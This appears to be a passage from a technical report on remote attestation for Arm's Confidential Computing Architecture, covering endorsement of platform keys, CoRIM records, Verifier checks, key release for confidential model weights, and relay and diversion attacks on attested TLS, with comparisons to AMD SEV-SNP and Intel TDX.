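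An offline Verifier does not receive new revocations with either method. An online one does, but if it queries the endorser or CA for every token, that party can see which servers a tenant uses and when. The Verifier can avoid this by periodically downloading the whole key database or revocation list, though its copy may be a few hours old.

Revocation is less developed for raw keys. Frost and colleagues mention that someone may inform the Verifier that a key is no longer valid, but they define no message for this. The companion draft on endorsements has records for keys and Reference Values but none for revocations. For now, each vendor has to agree on a method with each Verifier.

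Neither method hides the identity of a server that has its own key. Frost and colleagues advise deployments with privacy requirements to use the token only to obtain anonymous or pseudonymous keys. A Realm would show its token once to a service that its users trust, receive a key that reveals nothing about the server, and use that key with everyone else.

#### A certificate without an Implementation ID

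A key record ties each CPAK to one platform design. Frost and colleagues suggest that a Verifier with a certificate chain may not need the ID claims to verify the CPAK. They also don't require the certificate to contain the Implementation ID. If the certificate omits it, a compromised old platform could pass as a newer one.

Suppose a vendor's CA certifies two chip designs, and an attacker extracts the CPAK from a chip of the older design. The attacker signs a platform token containing the newer design's Implementation ID and firmware hashes. The certificate chain leads to the right root and the hashes match the newer design's Reference Values, so the Verifier accepts the token. A key lookup would stop this attack because no record links the old chip's key to the newer design's Implementation ID. A vendor that uses certificates should therefore put the Implementation ID in each one or run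 a separate CA for each design, and the Verifier has to check whichever the vendor chose.

A vendor that uses certified keys must also change the platform token's profile string. A Verifier that recognises only the reference profile will reject the token before it checks the certificates.

### The CoRIM profile for CCA

CoRIM, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, is a CBOR format in which suppliers deliver keys and Reference Values to Verifiers. The companion draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026), defines how to use it for CCA. The draft reached version 04 in June 2026. Each record consists of a subject and some facts about it.

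| Record | Subject | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Implementation ID and Instance ID | One CPAK public key |
| Platform Reference Values | Implementation ID | Firmware measurements, platform config and, where the platform reports them, boot keys and manufacturing details |
| Realm Reference Values | RIM | The RIM and, optionally, the REMs and RPV |

The draft's example key record is for an imaginary platform whose 32-byte Implementation ID spells out `acme-implementation-id-000000001`. The text gives the key's curve as secp256r1, also called P-256, but the encoded key is a P-384 key. A developer who hard-codes P-256 will be unable to load the example key.

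Each firmware entry in the platform record must include a hash and a signer ID. It may list several hashes for a component only if each uses a different algorithm, so it cannot list the hashes of two approved builds. Since a single record also has to describe the whole platform, a supplier apparently needs one record for each approved combination of builds. Three builds of the RMM and four of the monitor, approved in any combination, would need twelve records.

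#### Comparing platform config with a mask

The CoRIM record contains an expected value for the platform config claim and a mask with a 1 for every bit that the Verifier should compare.

In an invented example layout, the last two bits of the first byte give the memory protection level, with 01 for L1, 10 for L2 and 11 for L3. The table applies three rules to three possible claims, and all its values are in hexadecimal.

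| Rule | Value | Mask | `CFCFCFCF` (L3) | `CECFCFCF` (L2) | `CDCFCFCF` (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit must match | `CFCFCFCF` | `FFFFFFFF` | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| L3 only | `03000000` | `03000000` | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| L2 or above | `02000000` | `02000000` | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first rule, which comes from the draft's example, would also reject an L3 platform that differed in some harmless option elsewhere in the claim. The third rule works because L2 and L3 happen to share a bit that L1 lacks. A mask can test whether bits are equal but not whether a number is large enough, so "L2 or above" might need two records under another layout.

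#### Realm records

A Realm has no identifier comparable to the platform's Instance ID, so Deshpande and Fossati use the Realm Initial Measurement (RIM) as the subject of the Realm's record. They define no key record for Realms because the realm token already contains the public Realm Attestation Key (RAK), which the Verifier checks against the nonce in the platform token.

Only the RIM is mandatory in a Realm record. The model company has to add the REMs if it uses firmware boot, and the RPV if it wants separate records for its hospital and bank Realms.

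#### Gaps in the draft

The draft includes pseudocode for converting a token into a form that the Verifier can compare with these records, but it needs correcting before a developer uses it. It wrongly takes the RIM from the profile claim and the RPV from the platform config claim. It also puts the hashes of boot keys in a different field from the one used in the Reference Values, so the two would never match.

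The procedure requires the reference platform profile, which rules out tokens from platforms with certified keys. It does not convert the lifecycle claim, so the Verifier has to check for debugging separately. The draft's security considerations section contains only "TODO". Deshpande and Fossati published version 03 in January 2026, and version 04 expires on 28 December, so suppliers should expect the format to change again.

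### Who could act as the endorser

Frost and colleagues refer to an "authorized Endorser" but don't say who that is or who authorises it. In practice, whoever runs the Verifier decides which endorsers to accept. Four kinds of organisation could supply some of the material.

| Party | What it is in a position to know | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | How the architecture and reference firmware should behave | Which keys are in a licensee's chips |
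| Chip designer | Which CPAKs belong to its chips, and what protections the hardware has | What firmware a server maker has added |
| Server maker | The firmware and configuration it installs | Whether a CPAK is genuine, unless the chip designer confirms it |
| Cloud operator | Which machines it owns and where they are | Whether a CPAK is genuine, unless the chip designer confirms it |

The chip designer is the natural endorser for the CPAK because it controls the programming of the chip's secrets, or hires the factory that does it. Arm uses the term "manufacture reporter" for the party that reports on the hardware's condition. Its job includes distinguishing chips made for normal service from those made in an unsecured state for testing, which might otherwise look the same to a Verifier. Another role, firmware distribution, covers releasing and revoking firmware. Several companies may sign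 different parts of the firmware.

The cloud operator should not be the only endorser of the CPAK. If it were, it could generate a key on a laptop, add it to the database under a plausible Instance ID, and carry out the forgery described at the start of this section. The operator can still supplement the chip designer's endorsement, for example with a signed list of the chips in its own data centres. Such a list would exclude a genuine chip that an attacker had bought and taken home, which matters because CCA's baseline protections assume that attackers have no physical access to the server.

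This separation disappears when the operator designs its own processors, as Microsoft does with its Arm-based Cobalt chips, because the company that a tenant wants to exclude also vouches for the hardware. An independent audit of how the operator programs its chips and manages its key database would help, but the tenant would have to get it separately from the token.

### The boot keys claim

An endorsed CPAK shows that the chip is genuine. The optional boot keys claim (label 2405) shows whose firmware the chip will accept by listing hashes of the public keys that the boot code uses to check firmware signatures. Each entry has a type, the number of the active array, a position in that array and the hash. The type is CM if the chip manufacturer installed the key, or DM if the device manufacturer (usually the server maker) did.

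Deshpande and Fossati allow up to eight arrays of each type, with up to six keys in each. In their records, `cca.rotpk.CM.2.3` stands for the chip manufacturer's key at position 3 of array 2, counting from zero. An endorser can list every key or only the one in use.

The signer ID in the software components claim identifies who signed the firmware that is running now, whereas the boot keys determine who can sign the firmware that runs after the next restart. A server could be running approved firmware and still be ready to accept a build signed by someone unknown to the tenant. That build's measurement would appear in later platform tokens, but a Verifier that checks the boot keys can flag an unfamiliar key before anyone uses it.

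Coles told Tabata that a device manufacturer which owns the firmware for the main and system control processors would normally install the keys for checking it. Coles added that if the chip manufacturer leaves any of its own key positions empty, test code run by the device manufacturer could insert new keys there and then select them. The chip manufacturer therefore has to fill the whole CM array before handing over the chip. If it forgets, an inserted key will not match the endorsed hash, but the mismatch will be detected only if the platform reports the claim and the Verifier checks it.

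### Systems with several roots of trust

A server with two processor sockets may have two RSEs, each able to derive a CPAK. The simplest solution is for one of them to sign for the whole machine. Coles described how this could work:

- If the manufacturer joins all the chiplets, the pieces of silicon that make up one processor, before it programs their secrets, it can derive one CPAK for the assembled processor or choose one RSE as the primary.
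- If it programs them separately, it records a CPAK for each. After assembly, only the primary RSE's key signs tokens.
- If an operator can swap processors between servers, the processor in the primary socket signs. A swap changes the server's Instance ID, but the new key is already in the database, so verification still succeeds.

Processors that are programmed separately still need a shared GUK to recognise each other. An attacker who learns this key could connect a fake RSE in the second socket. The genuine RSE in the first socket would accept the fake and keep signing valid platform tokens, although half the machine no longer met CCA's guarantees. Giving each chip its own key therefore does not remove the danger of a leaked group key on these systems.

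For systems that cannot select a single signer during startup, the draft by Frost and colleagues defines an optional peer-signers claim (label 2406), in which one root of trust identifies the others. Suppose a Realm starts on socket A, whose RSE signs the platform token, and the hypervisor later moves the Realm's virtual processors to socket B. The model company needs to know in advance that B is also genuine and runs approved firmware. The Verifier learns from the claim that B exists, but the draft leaves the claim's format to the implementer and does not specify whether the Verifier should also obtain a token from B. The vendor has to settle this in its profile document, and without one a careful Verifier should reject tokens that contain the claim.

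### What chip makers publish

NVIDIA already runs most of the services that an endorser would need, at least for its other products. Its Attestation Suite, which it presents as a way to verify GPU infrastructure, consists of a remote Verifier, a RIM Service that distributes reference measurements, and an OCSP service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. RIM here stands for Reference Integrity Manifest, not a Realm's initial measurement.

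NVIDIA also describes a public web service for attestation certificates in *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a guide that covers network adapters. NVIDIA's product page for Vera, its Arm-based server processor, lists confidential computing as a feature.

NVIDIA could use the same services to supply certificates, revocation answers and CoRIM files for a processor. But a tenant cannot assume that a root certificate for GPUs also authenticates the CPAK in a Vera processor, or that Vera uses certificates for its CPAK at all. The tenant needs a document from NVIDIA that specifies how to authenticate the CPAK that signs Vera platform tokens.

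In 2025, Fujitsu asked how to export a public key for each chip, including whether the RSE could send it through a serial port. The questions suggest that Fujitsu was considering individual keys for MONAKA, but Fujitsu did not announce an endorsement service in them.

Before relying on any CCA platform, whether from NVIDIA, Fujitsu, Microsoft or another company, a tenant should get answers to these questions:

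- Who signs the key records or certificates, and where can a Verifier obtain them?
- Does each chip have its own CPAK, and if not, how many share one?
- How quickly do revocations reach the Verifier?
- If the vendor uses certificates, what ties each one to an Implementation ID?

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private half of an elliptic-curve key from its public half, and the CPAK in the token draft's worked example is an elliptic-curve key. CPAK public keys are in Verifiers' databases or in certificates attached to tokens, so an attacker with such a computer could forge platform tokens without access to the server that holds the private key.

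The token format allows a replacement, because Frost and colleagues require no particular signature algorithm. They expect each platform to use one algorithm and Verifiers to support several. They recommend commonly adopted algorithms such as those in RFC 9053, a COSE specification from August 2022 whose public-key signature schemes all use elliptic curves. Neither their draft nor Trusted Firmware-M's integration guide names a post-quantum algorithm for the CPAK or sets a date for adopting one.

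The RSE's first boot loader already checks the second with LMS, a signature scheme based on hash functions that should withstand quantum computers. But by default, the second boot loader checks later images with elliptic-curve signatures.

LMS would be a poor choice for the CPAK. An LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, 1,024 with the settings in the guide, and the signer must never reuse a one-time part of the key. A firmware publisher that signs a few releases a year can keep track of which parts it has used. An RSE that derives the same CPAK at every startup would need a permanent counter that no attacker could reset. If it also signed 2,000 tokens a day under the direct model, it would use up the key in about half a day.

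Arm has drafted an extension to its PSA Certified Crypto API, a standard set of cryptographic functions, that adds two more suitable post-quantum signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which don't need a counter. The extension gives firmware developers a common way to call these algorithms but doesn't require any platform to sign tokens with them.

An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 in the worked example, so using it would increase the platform token from 1,522 bytes to about 4.7 KB. That would have exceeded Arm's old limit of 4 KB for the complete CCA token.

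Servers already in use would be harder to convert. If a firmware update gave each HES a new post-quantum CPAK, the endorser would have to collect the new public keys from machines in other companies' data centres, long after the factory step that authenticates such keys. Each HES could sign its new key with the old CPAK, as long as it does so while elliptic-curve signatures are still secure. A vendor that uses a certificate chain would also have to replace every signature in it up to the root, because an attacker who could forge any one of them could certify their own CPAK.

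## What a Verifier checks and what a passing result proves

A Verifier must check a CCA token in a particular order because several checks rely on data that earlier checks have shown to be trustworthy. The table follows the verification steps of Frost and colleagues and adds some that they describe elsewhere or leave to the Verifier's operator. The last column gives the false conclusion that could result from skipping only that step.

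| Step | Check | False conclusion if skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | Decode the wrapper and both tokens, and recognise both profiles | A claim means what it would mean in some other format |
| 2. Find the platform key | Look up the CPAK or validate its certificates, and check for revocation | A key made on a laptop belongs to a real chip |
| 3. Platform signature | Verify it with the CPAK | The HES produced these platform claims |
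| 4. Binding | Compare the hash of the realm public key with the platform nonce | The Realm runs on the server that the platform token describes |
| 5. Realm signature | Verify it with the RAK | The RMM produced these Realm claims |
| 6. Challenge | Compare it with the one the Verifier issued | The RMM signed the realm token recently |
| 7. Lifecycle | Require a value from 0x3000 to 0x30ff | Nobody can inspect the firmware through a debug interface |
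| 8. Measurements | Compare the firmware, platform config, RIM and REMs with Reference Values | A genuine server is running the right software |
| 9. Policy | Decide whether this Realm may have what it requests | Any Realm that passes may have any key |

The draft covers the challenge in a section on freshness but omits it from the list of checks in its verification section. A developer who implemented only that list would accept recorded tokens. The missing check is easy to overlook when following Arm's tutorial *Use the verification service*, in which the developer submits a saved sample token to a public Verifier and receives a result. A saved token cannot contain a challenge issued after the RMM signed it, so the tutorial doesn't test freshness.

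Frost and colleagues allow a Verifier to report a recoverable debug state as a contraindication instead of a failed verification. The key server should refuse the request in either case, but a contraindication means that the platform is only temporarily unsuitable and a later attempt may succeed.

Parsing exposes the Verifier to attack because it must decode the token before it can check any signature. Veraison and Trustee, two open-source projects for building Verifiers, use a separate plugin for each kind of platform. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, point out that these plugins run as native code inside the Verifier, so a flaw in one platform's parser can compromise the results for every platform. They propose running each plugin in a WebAssembly sandbox and including the plugin's hash in the result, so that a relying party can decide whether to trust the code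 that checked the evidence. They built such plugins for AMD and Intel platforms but not for CCA.

### Releasing a key through Veraison

*Run an end-to-end Attestation Flow with Arm CCA*, an Arm walkthrough by de Grandmaison and Howard (last updated on 1 September 2026), shows a Realm obtaining a secret after attestation. It uses a small key server from the Veraison project and runs the Realm on Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, a software simulator of a processor with RME. For the model company, the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights.

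Linaro's *Supporting Confidential Computing on Arm With Open Source Software* (2025) describes how the parts divide the work:

1. A program in the Realm requests a secret named `skywalker`, and the key server replies with a 64-byte challenge.
2. The program obtains a CCA token through the Linux kernel's attestation files and sends it to the key server, along with a public encryption key called a wrapping key.
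3. The key server forwards the token to a Verifier, by default a public Veraison service that Linaro runs for testing.
4. The Verifier checks the platform token against its policy and returns an Attestation Result.
5. The key server compares the RIM in the realm token with its own list of approved values.
6. If both checks succeed, the key server encrypts the secret with the wrapping key, and the program decrypts it inside the Realm.

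The Verifier's approval in step 4 therefore covers the platform but not the guest. If a key server's developer assumed it covered both and left out step 5, any Realm on a genuine platform could obtain the secret.

The first attempt in Arm's walkthrough fails because the key server has no approved RIM. The server prints the RIM from the rejected token and the option that adds it to the approved list. After the server restarts with that option, the same request succeeds and returns the text "May the force be with you."

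Copying the RIM from the Realm under test makes the check circular. Arm uses this shortcut only for demonstration, notes that production systems need their own process for generating Reference Values, and warns that this key server is not designed for production. Less obviously, the host could swap the kernel on the Realm's disk and still pass, because the launch command boots the Realm from a UEFI firmware image and that disk, but the key server's list contains a RIM and no REMs. Islet's attestation example has the same gap because the REMs in its Reference Values are only placeholders.

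### What an "affirming" result covers

Arm's second walkthrough replaces the small key server with Trustee but still uses Linaro's Verifier to check CCA tokens. The Attestation Result rates the Realm in eight categories defined in a proposed IETF standard and gives an overall status. As in the first walkthrough, the first request fails because nobody has registered the RIM.

| Category | Before registering the RIM | After |
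|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Affirming: genuine | Affirming: genuine |
| Executables | Warning: unrecognised | Affirming: recognised and approved |
| Runtime opaque (whether outsiders can read the Realm's memory) | No claim | Affirming: memory encryption |
| Instance identity, configuration, file system, storage, sourced data | No claim | No claim |
| Overall status | Warning | Affirming |

The overall status is "affirming" even though the Verifier makes no claim in five of the eight categories. The status can be affirming without a rating for the platform's configuration, so a key server that needs assurance about the configuration has to require that rating.

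The rating for memory encryption also changes between the two runs, although the only new information is the approved RIM. Frost and colleagues suggest deriving this rating indirectly from the hardware, the executables and the identity of the platform. The Verifier therefore infers the rating from recognising the system, and may not have read a memory protection level from the platform config claim.

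In both runs, the Verifier rates the hardware "genuine", although the Realm is running on a simulator. The result is correct by the Verifier's rules, because Linaro set up the service for CCA platforms that do not yet exist in silicon. "Genuine" means that the evidence matches what the Verifier's operator has endorsed. A production key server that accepted results from this test service could release its keys to a simulator whose memory anyone can read.

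In this walkthrough, the Attestation Result remains valid for 30 minutes, during which the key server can accept it without a new token from the Realm. A company that wants each key release to depend on a new challenge has to shorten that period or request a new result each time.

### Exact firmware hashes or trusted signers

Frost and colleagues describe a policy that is stricter than trusting a signer ID but looser than requiring exact firmware measurements. Under this policy, the Verifier keeps a record of a supplier's releases and accepts any build from a certain point onward.

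Suppose a supplier has released builds 1 to 5 of the RMM. Builds 1 to 3 have a flaw that lets the host read Realm memory, and build 4 fixes it.

| Situation | Exact hashes of builds 4 and 5 | Trusted signer ID | Any recorded release from build 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server still runs build 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| The provider installs the new build 6 | Reject until the company approves it | Accept | Reject until the supplier's record reaches the Verifier |
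| A thief signs a doctored build with the supplier's key | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A server updates live from build 4 to build 5 | Accept only with a valid activity log | Accept | Accept only with a valid activity log |

The signer policy avoids outages that exact hashes can cause. If the provider updates its servers overnight, a key server that checks exact hashes can reject every updated machine, leaving the model company unable to start new Realms in the morning. The provider can avoid most of this problem by announcing the new measurements before it installs a build.

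However, the signer policy also means the company trusts everything the supplier has ever signed, including flawed releases and perhaps test builds. The platform's rollback protection may block old builds, but the platform token has no claim for the lowest version the platform will install. For weights worth stealing, the company should require exact measurements or a minimum release, at least for the RMM, the monitor and the HES firmware, because a flaw in any of these could expose a Realm or allow false evidence about it.

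The company has to rely on Reference Values for the guest's software, because a realm token has no signer ID. These values can also be too permissive. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an August 2026 advisory in which Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies generated by its Contrast software did not detect every substituted container image. An attacker could exploit such a gap without forging any evidence.

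### From valid tokens to a safe key

When every check passes, the model company wants to conclude that its decryption key will reach only the software it approved. That conclusion needs six further premises:

1. The endorser is honest and careful, so the CPAK belongs to a genuine HES.
2. The RMM and the monitor work correctly.
3. The processor enforces the isolation that the firmware sets up.
4. The memory protection is strong enough for the physical access an attacker could get.
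5. The channel that carries the key ends in the attested Realm.
6. The approved software does not leak the key.

The simulator illustrates the first premise, because the Verifier's cryptography worked but its verdict depended on which platforms Linaro had decided to endorse. How endorsements are delivered also matters. Islet's guide tells users to send the public CPAK and the Reference Values to the verification service over a safe channel.

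The Verifier cannot check the third premise from any claim in the token. The Implementation ID only identifies the design, so the Verifier has to rely on the chip maker or an independent evaluation for assurance that the design blocks forbidden memory accesses. Side channels weaken this premise even on a chip that follows the architecture.

The fourth premise depends on where the server is. Running a Realm on a platform with memory encryption but no integrity protection may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, where few people can attach a probe to the memory chips, but would be a poor choice in an unattended building. The platform config claim can include the protection level, but the token does not contain the server's location, and only the company can judge who might get physical access.

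The sixth premise is that the company's own code keeps the decryption key secret. If the approved program writes the key to a log on the host's disk, the RIM will still match the expected value on every launch. Attestation identifies the approved software, but only a review of that software can show whether it leaks the key.

### What the firmware proof covers

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the second premise. They published their proof in 2022 at OSDI, an operating systems conference, and described it again in the 2023 article. They modelled an early prototype of the RMM and the monitor, and assumed a hostile hypervisor that could send the RMM any of 19 commands, for example to create a Realm, load a page or run a virtual processor.

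The firmware runs on many processor cores at once, which made the proof much harder. Two virtual processors can need new memory at the same moment, so the RMM locks parts of a Realm's four-level page table rather than all of it. It locks the next level before it unlocks the current one. Li and colleagues had to develop new proof techniques for this kind of locking, which nobody had previously verified in a real system.

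The proven confidentiality property means that other Realms and the untrusted system software cannot observe changes a Realm makes to its private data. The integrity property means that only the Realm can change that data.

The proof assumes several of the other premises. It excludes physical and side-channel attacks, and it assumes that a Realm does not reveal its own data, deliberately or by accident, and that the hardware behaves as the architecture specifies. No RME processor was available at the time, so Li and colleagues ran the firmware on an Arm simulator and measured its performance on an older board without RME.

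Both properties concern a Realm's data. The model company also needs the RMM to report the right RIM and keep the RAK secret, and neither property covers this.

The RMM has changed a lot since the prototype, whose 19 commands include no counterpart to `RMI_RTT_INIT_RIPAS`, one of the calls that extend the RIM. Version 2.0 of the specification changed the hypervisor's commands again, and current designs must also handle separate memory encryption for each Realm and live firmware updates. The proof is still good evidence that the design can protect Realms from a hostile hypervisor, and Li and colleagues note that formal methods work has continued as the firmware evolves.

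### Formal analyses of the attestation protocol

Proofs about firmware do not show whether the messages between the HES, the RMM and the Verifier achieve their purpose. Researchers have modelled these messages separately, and the results depend on what the model assumes. *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*, for instance, assumes the CPAK is correct, so its results do not cover a dishonest or careless endorser.

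In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar studied Arm CCA and Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. When Sardar included the initialization phase in the model, it revealed violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy that earlier models of the attestation protocol alone could not reveal. The violations concern the components that Intel asks users to trust and are not evidence of a flaw in CCA. They show why an analysis of CCA should include the steps that create and deliver its keys.

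### A wrapping key that nobody attested

The fifth premise can fail even if the others hold. In the Veraison example, the key server encrypts the secret with the wrapping key that arrives alongside the token. Arm's *Overview of the Software Architecture* presents the wrapping key as an additional protection but describes no cryptographic link between it and the token.

If nothing links the token to the wrapping key, the host can steal the model company's decryption key. The host carries the Realm's network traffic, so it can leave the token untouched and replace the wrapping key with its own. The token still passes all nine checks, and the key server then encrypts the decryption key with the host's wrapping key.

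The Realm can prevent this by using the challenge field to cover both values:

realm challenge = SHA-512(Verifier's challenge || public wrapping key)

The result is 64 bytes, the size the RMM accepts. The key server repeats the calculation with the wrapping key it received and tells the Verifier to check for that hash instead of the original challenge. If the host swaps the wrapping key, the hashes differ and the request fails. Intel's key server gets the same protection by taking the wrapping key from a claim in its attestation token rather than from an unprotected part of the message.

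### Diversion to another server

A single encrypted reply can deliver a decryption key, but customers who send questions to the model need a continuing connection. Such connections usually use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In an ordinary TLS handshake, the client and server agree on secret keys, and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's software. In 2026, researchers found serious weaknesses in several versions of it.

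*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a draft protocol submitted to the IETF. Both send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client can verify that it has reached a genuine confidential machine running the right software, but no longer whose machine it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to a different server that also passes attestation. According to the abstract of a talk on the paper, the IETF and an attestation group at the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, have acknowledged the attacks.

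The same would happen with CCA evidence if a protocol used it that way. Suppose an attacker launches the model company's approved image on a CCA server in their own laboratory. The server's CPAK is genuine, its firmware is approved and the realm's RIM is correct. A customer whose software checks only the evidence could send questions to that server, where the attacker can probe the memory chips.

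*TEE Anchor* (2026) treats diversion as a threat only when it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. This is broadly right for confidentiality, since the software and the isolation are the same on both servers. But a customer may need a particular server for legal reasons or because it holds their records, and diversion defeats that purpose even if nobody physically attacks the hardware.

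### Relay attacks and the seven binding methods

In a relay attack, the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. The attacker receives the client's challenge, passes it to a genuine Realm, collects the evidence and presents it as its own. The machine where the connection ends needs no confidential-computing hardware, so the attacker can read the customer's data there.

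Attested TLS tries to prevent this by including a value from the connection in the signed evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, used ProVerif to test this approach in protocols that produce the evidence during the TLS handshake. They considered four values:

- a random number that the client sends as part of TLS;
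- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation;
- the "early exporter", a value calculated from the client's opening message;
- the server's public key.

None of the seven methods tested prevented relay attacks. The methods used each value alone and three combinations: the attestation number with the early exporter, the attestation number with the public key, and all three together.

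A random number does not stop a relay, because the attacker can forward it to the genuine Realm. The early exporter adds little, since the attacker can forward the client's opening message too. The public key stops a simple relay, because the attacker also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. The researchers assume that the attacker may obtain that key, for example through a bug in the server's code or because another system supplied the key to the server. In their later Internet-Draft, Sardar and colleagues add poor random numbers as a possible cause of key exposure. They cite AMD Zen 5 processors, some of which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

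That assumption is the main ground for contesting the result. An attacker who can read a TLS key inside a Realm may also be able to read the customer's data there, and would then have little need for a relay. The result matters more if a copy of the TLS key exists outside the Realm, or if a brief leak gives the attacker a key that works for later connections. *TEE Anchor* classifies protocols that bind the server's certificate as robust and those that bind only a random number as weak. Sardar and colleagues reject that distinction because a key can leak without any physical attack.

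TLS derives the key for application data from the handshake messages, including the server's final one, so a server that signs its evidence earlier in the handshake cannot include anything derived from that key. Sardar and colleagues therefore doubt that evidence produced during the handshake can ever be tied securely to the application data.

The findings led to CVE-2026-33697, a vulnerability with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The team behind the IETF draft protocol withdrew it in July 2026. Privasys, a vendor of attested TLS software, retired two implementations in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable.

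### Which results apply to CCA

The relay attack exploits what a protocol puts in the challenge field and does not break either CCA token. A CCA realm token has the same kind of field as AMD and Intel evidence, so any of the seven methods would have the same weakness if a developer used it with a Realm as the TLS server. The researchers name Arm CCA as an example of an attester in their model, although they call it "composite" where Frost and colleagues call it "layered". None of the published advisories mentions CCA in its title, and two specifically concern code for Intel and AMD evidence.

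The researchers modelled a TLS server that provides evidence to a client, and they make no claims about other configurations. In Islet's *Software attestation*, the Realm is the TLS client, and the relying party runs the server with a custom certificate check. The 2026 results don't establish whether that arrangement is secure, so Islet's protocol would need its own analysis.

The wrapping-key exchange avoids the timing problem because the key server encrypts the secret directly with the attested key. Like the combination of a random number and a public key, it fails if the private wrapping key leaks. A Realm can reduce that risk by generating a new wrapping key for each request and deleting it afterwards.

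### Proposed fixes and the defenders' reply

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to attest after the handshake and know of no attacks on that approach. The Realm and the client first establish their session keys. The client then sends a new challenge, and the Realm requests a token whose challenge field covers that challenge and a value derived from the session's secret. A relayed token fails because the attacker's session with the client has a different secret. Applications that attest repeatedly during a connection need this mechanism anyway, which weakens the case for adding a second one inside the handshake.

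Some developers have kept attestation inside the handshake and tried to strengthen it. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, report that their Cocos AI software now uses what the researchers call level 2 binding, which ties the evidence to the key that protects handshake messages. This is stronger than binding to a public key but weaker than level 3, which ties the evidence to the key that protects application data. Implementation errors can defeat any of these designs. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its code for AMD machines could accept evidence with an empty binding field.

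Diversion needs a different remedy, since a diverted client has a properly attested connection to the wrong machine. An IETF draft on use cases would require attestation to supplement ordinary server authentication instead of replacing it. It would also tie evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives each machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes proving which organisation owns the machine, so that a client can reject hardware in an attacker's laboratory. It also presents this as a defence against relay attacks, but it works against them only if an attacker needs physical access to obtain the TLS key.

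Defenders of confidential computing reply that the attacks break only one way of using attestation. Van Lare (2026) makes this case in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. Van Lare accepts the findings but points out that the hardware still isolates data and produces genuine evidence. Instead of attested TLS, Van Lare recommends verifying each confidential machine first, then giving it a shared secret to authenticate later connections. A machine that never passed attestation would not have the secret, so it could not impersonate one that did.

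This works against the relay attack, provided that the secret reaches the attested machine, which again requires an attested wrapping key. Van Lare's further claim that the method prevents diversion is too strong, because the attacker's laboratory server in the earlier example can pass attestation and request the secret. To exclude that server, the model company's key server must also check the Instance ID against a list of the provider's machines, which works only if each chip has its own CPAK.

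## How Arm's evidence differs from AMD's and Intel's

If the model company also rents servers with AMD or Intel processors, its Verifier has to handle two more kinds of evidence. AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), produces an attestation report, and Intel's TDX produces a quote. Both describe the initial contents of a virtual machine and the firmware beneath it, and both include 64 bytes from the caller, as a CCA token does.

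According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the guest requests a report by sending its 64 bytes to the AMD Secure Processor, an isolated processor on the same chip. The hypervisor carries the message but cannot read it, and any change it makes would be detected. The Secure Processor measured the guest at launch, so it can fill in and sign the whole report without help from other firmware.

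Intel's TDX module, which manages confidential virtual machines on the main processor, writes a report and protects it with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A quoting enclave, a protected program that relies on Intel's older SGX technology, then checks the code and signs the report's contents as a quote for remote parties to verify.

The CCA column in the table describes the delegated model.

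| | CCA token | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | CBOR maps of labelled claims | Fixed binary layout, 1,184 bytes | Binary header and body with fixed fields, then signature data |
| Signatures, apart from certificates | Two | One | Two |
| Component that signs the virtual machine's measurement | RMM | AMD Secure Processor | Quoting enclave |
| Launch measurement | RIM, 32 to 64 bytes | One 48-byte hash | One 48-byte hash (MRTD) |
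| Runtime registers | Four REMs | None | Four (RTMR0 to RTMR3) |
| Caller data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Firmware version reporting | Hash and signer ID for each component | Security version number for each component | Security version numbers, and a hash of the TDX module |
| Key endorsement | Key record or certificate chain, as the vendor chooses | Certificate from AMD | Certificate from Intel |
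| Owner of the root of trust | Each chip vendor | AMD | Intel |

AMD's lack of runtime registers matters if the company uses firmware boot. An AMD report covers only what the host loaded at launch, so evidence about a kernel that the firmware loads later has to come from another source, such as a virtual TPM.

### Labelled claims and fixed layouts

A program finds the launch measurement in an AMD report at a fixed position, the 48 bytes starting at byte 144. In a realm token, it looks for label 44238 and reads the value that follows. Arm can therefore add a claim without moving the others, and a Verifier that does not support the new label can skip it and read the rest.

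Fixed layouts are harder to extend. In July, Kannan (2025, *verifier*) proposed that Trustee accept version 5 of AMD's report. Another developer warned that Trustee's parsing library failed on these reports, which had new fields. The maintainers merged the change on 15 September, after a new release of the library. They left it to a later update to pass the new fields to Trustee's policies.

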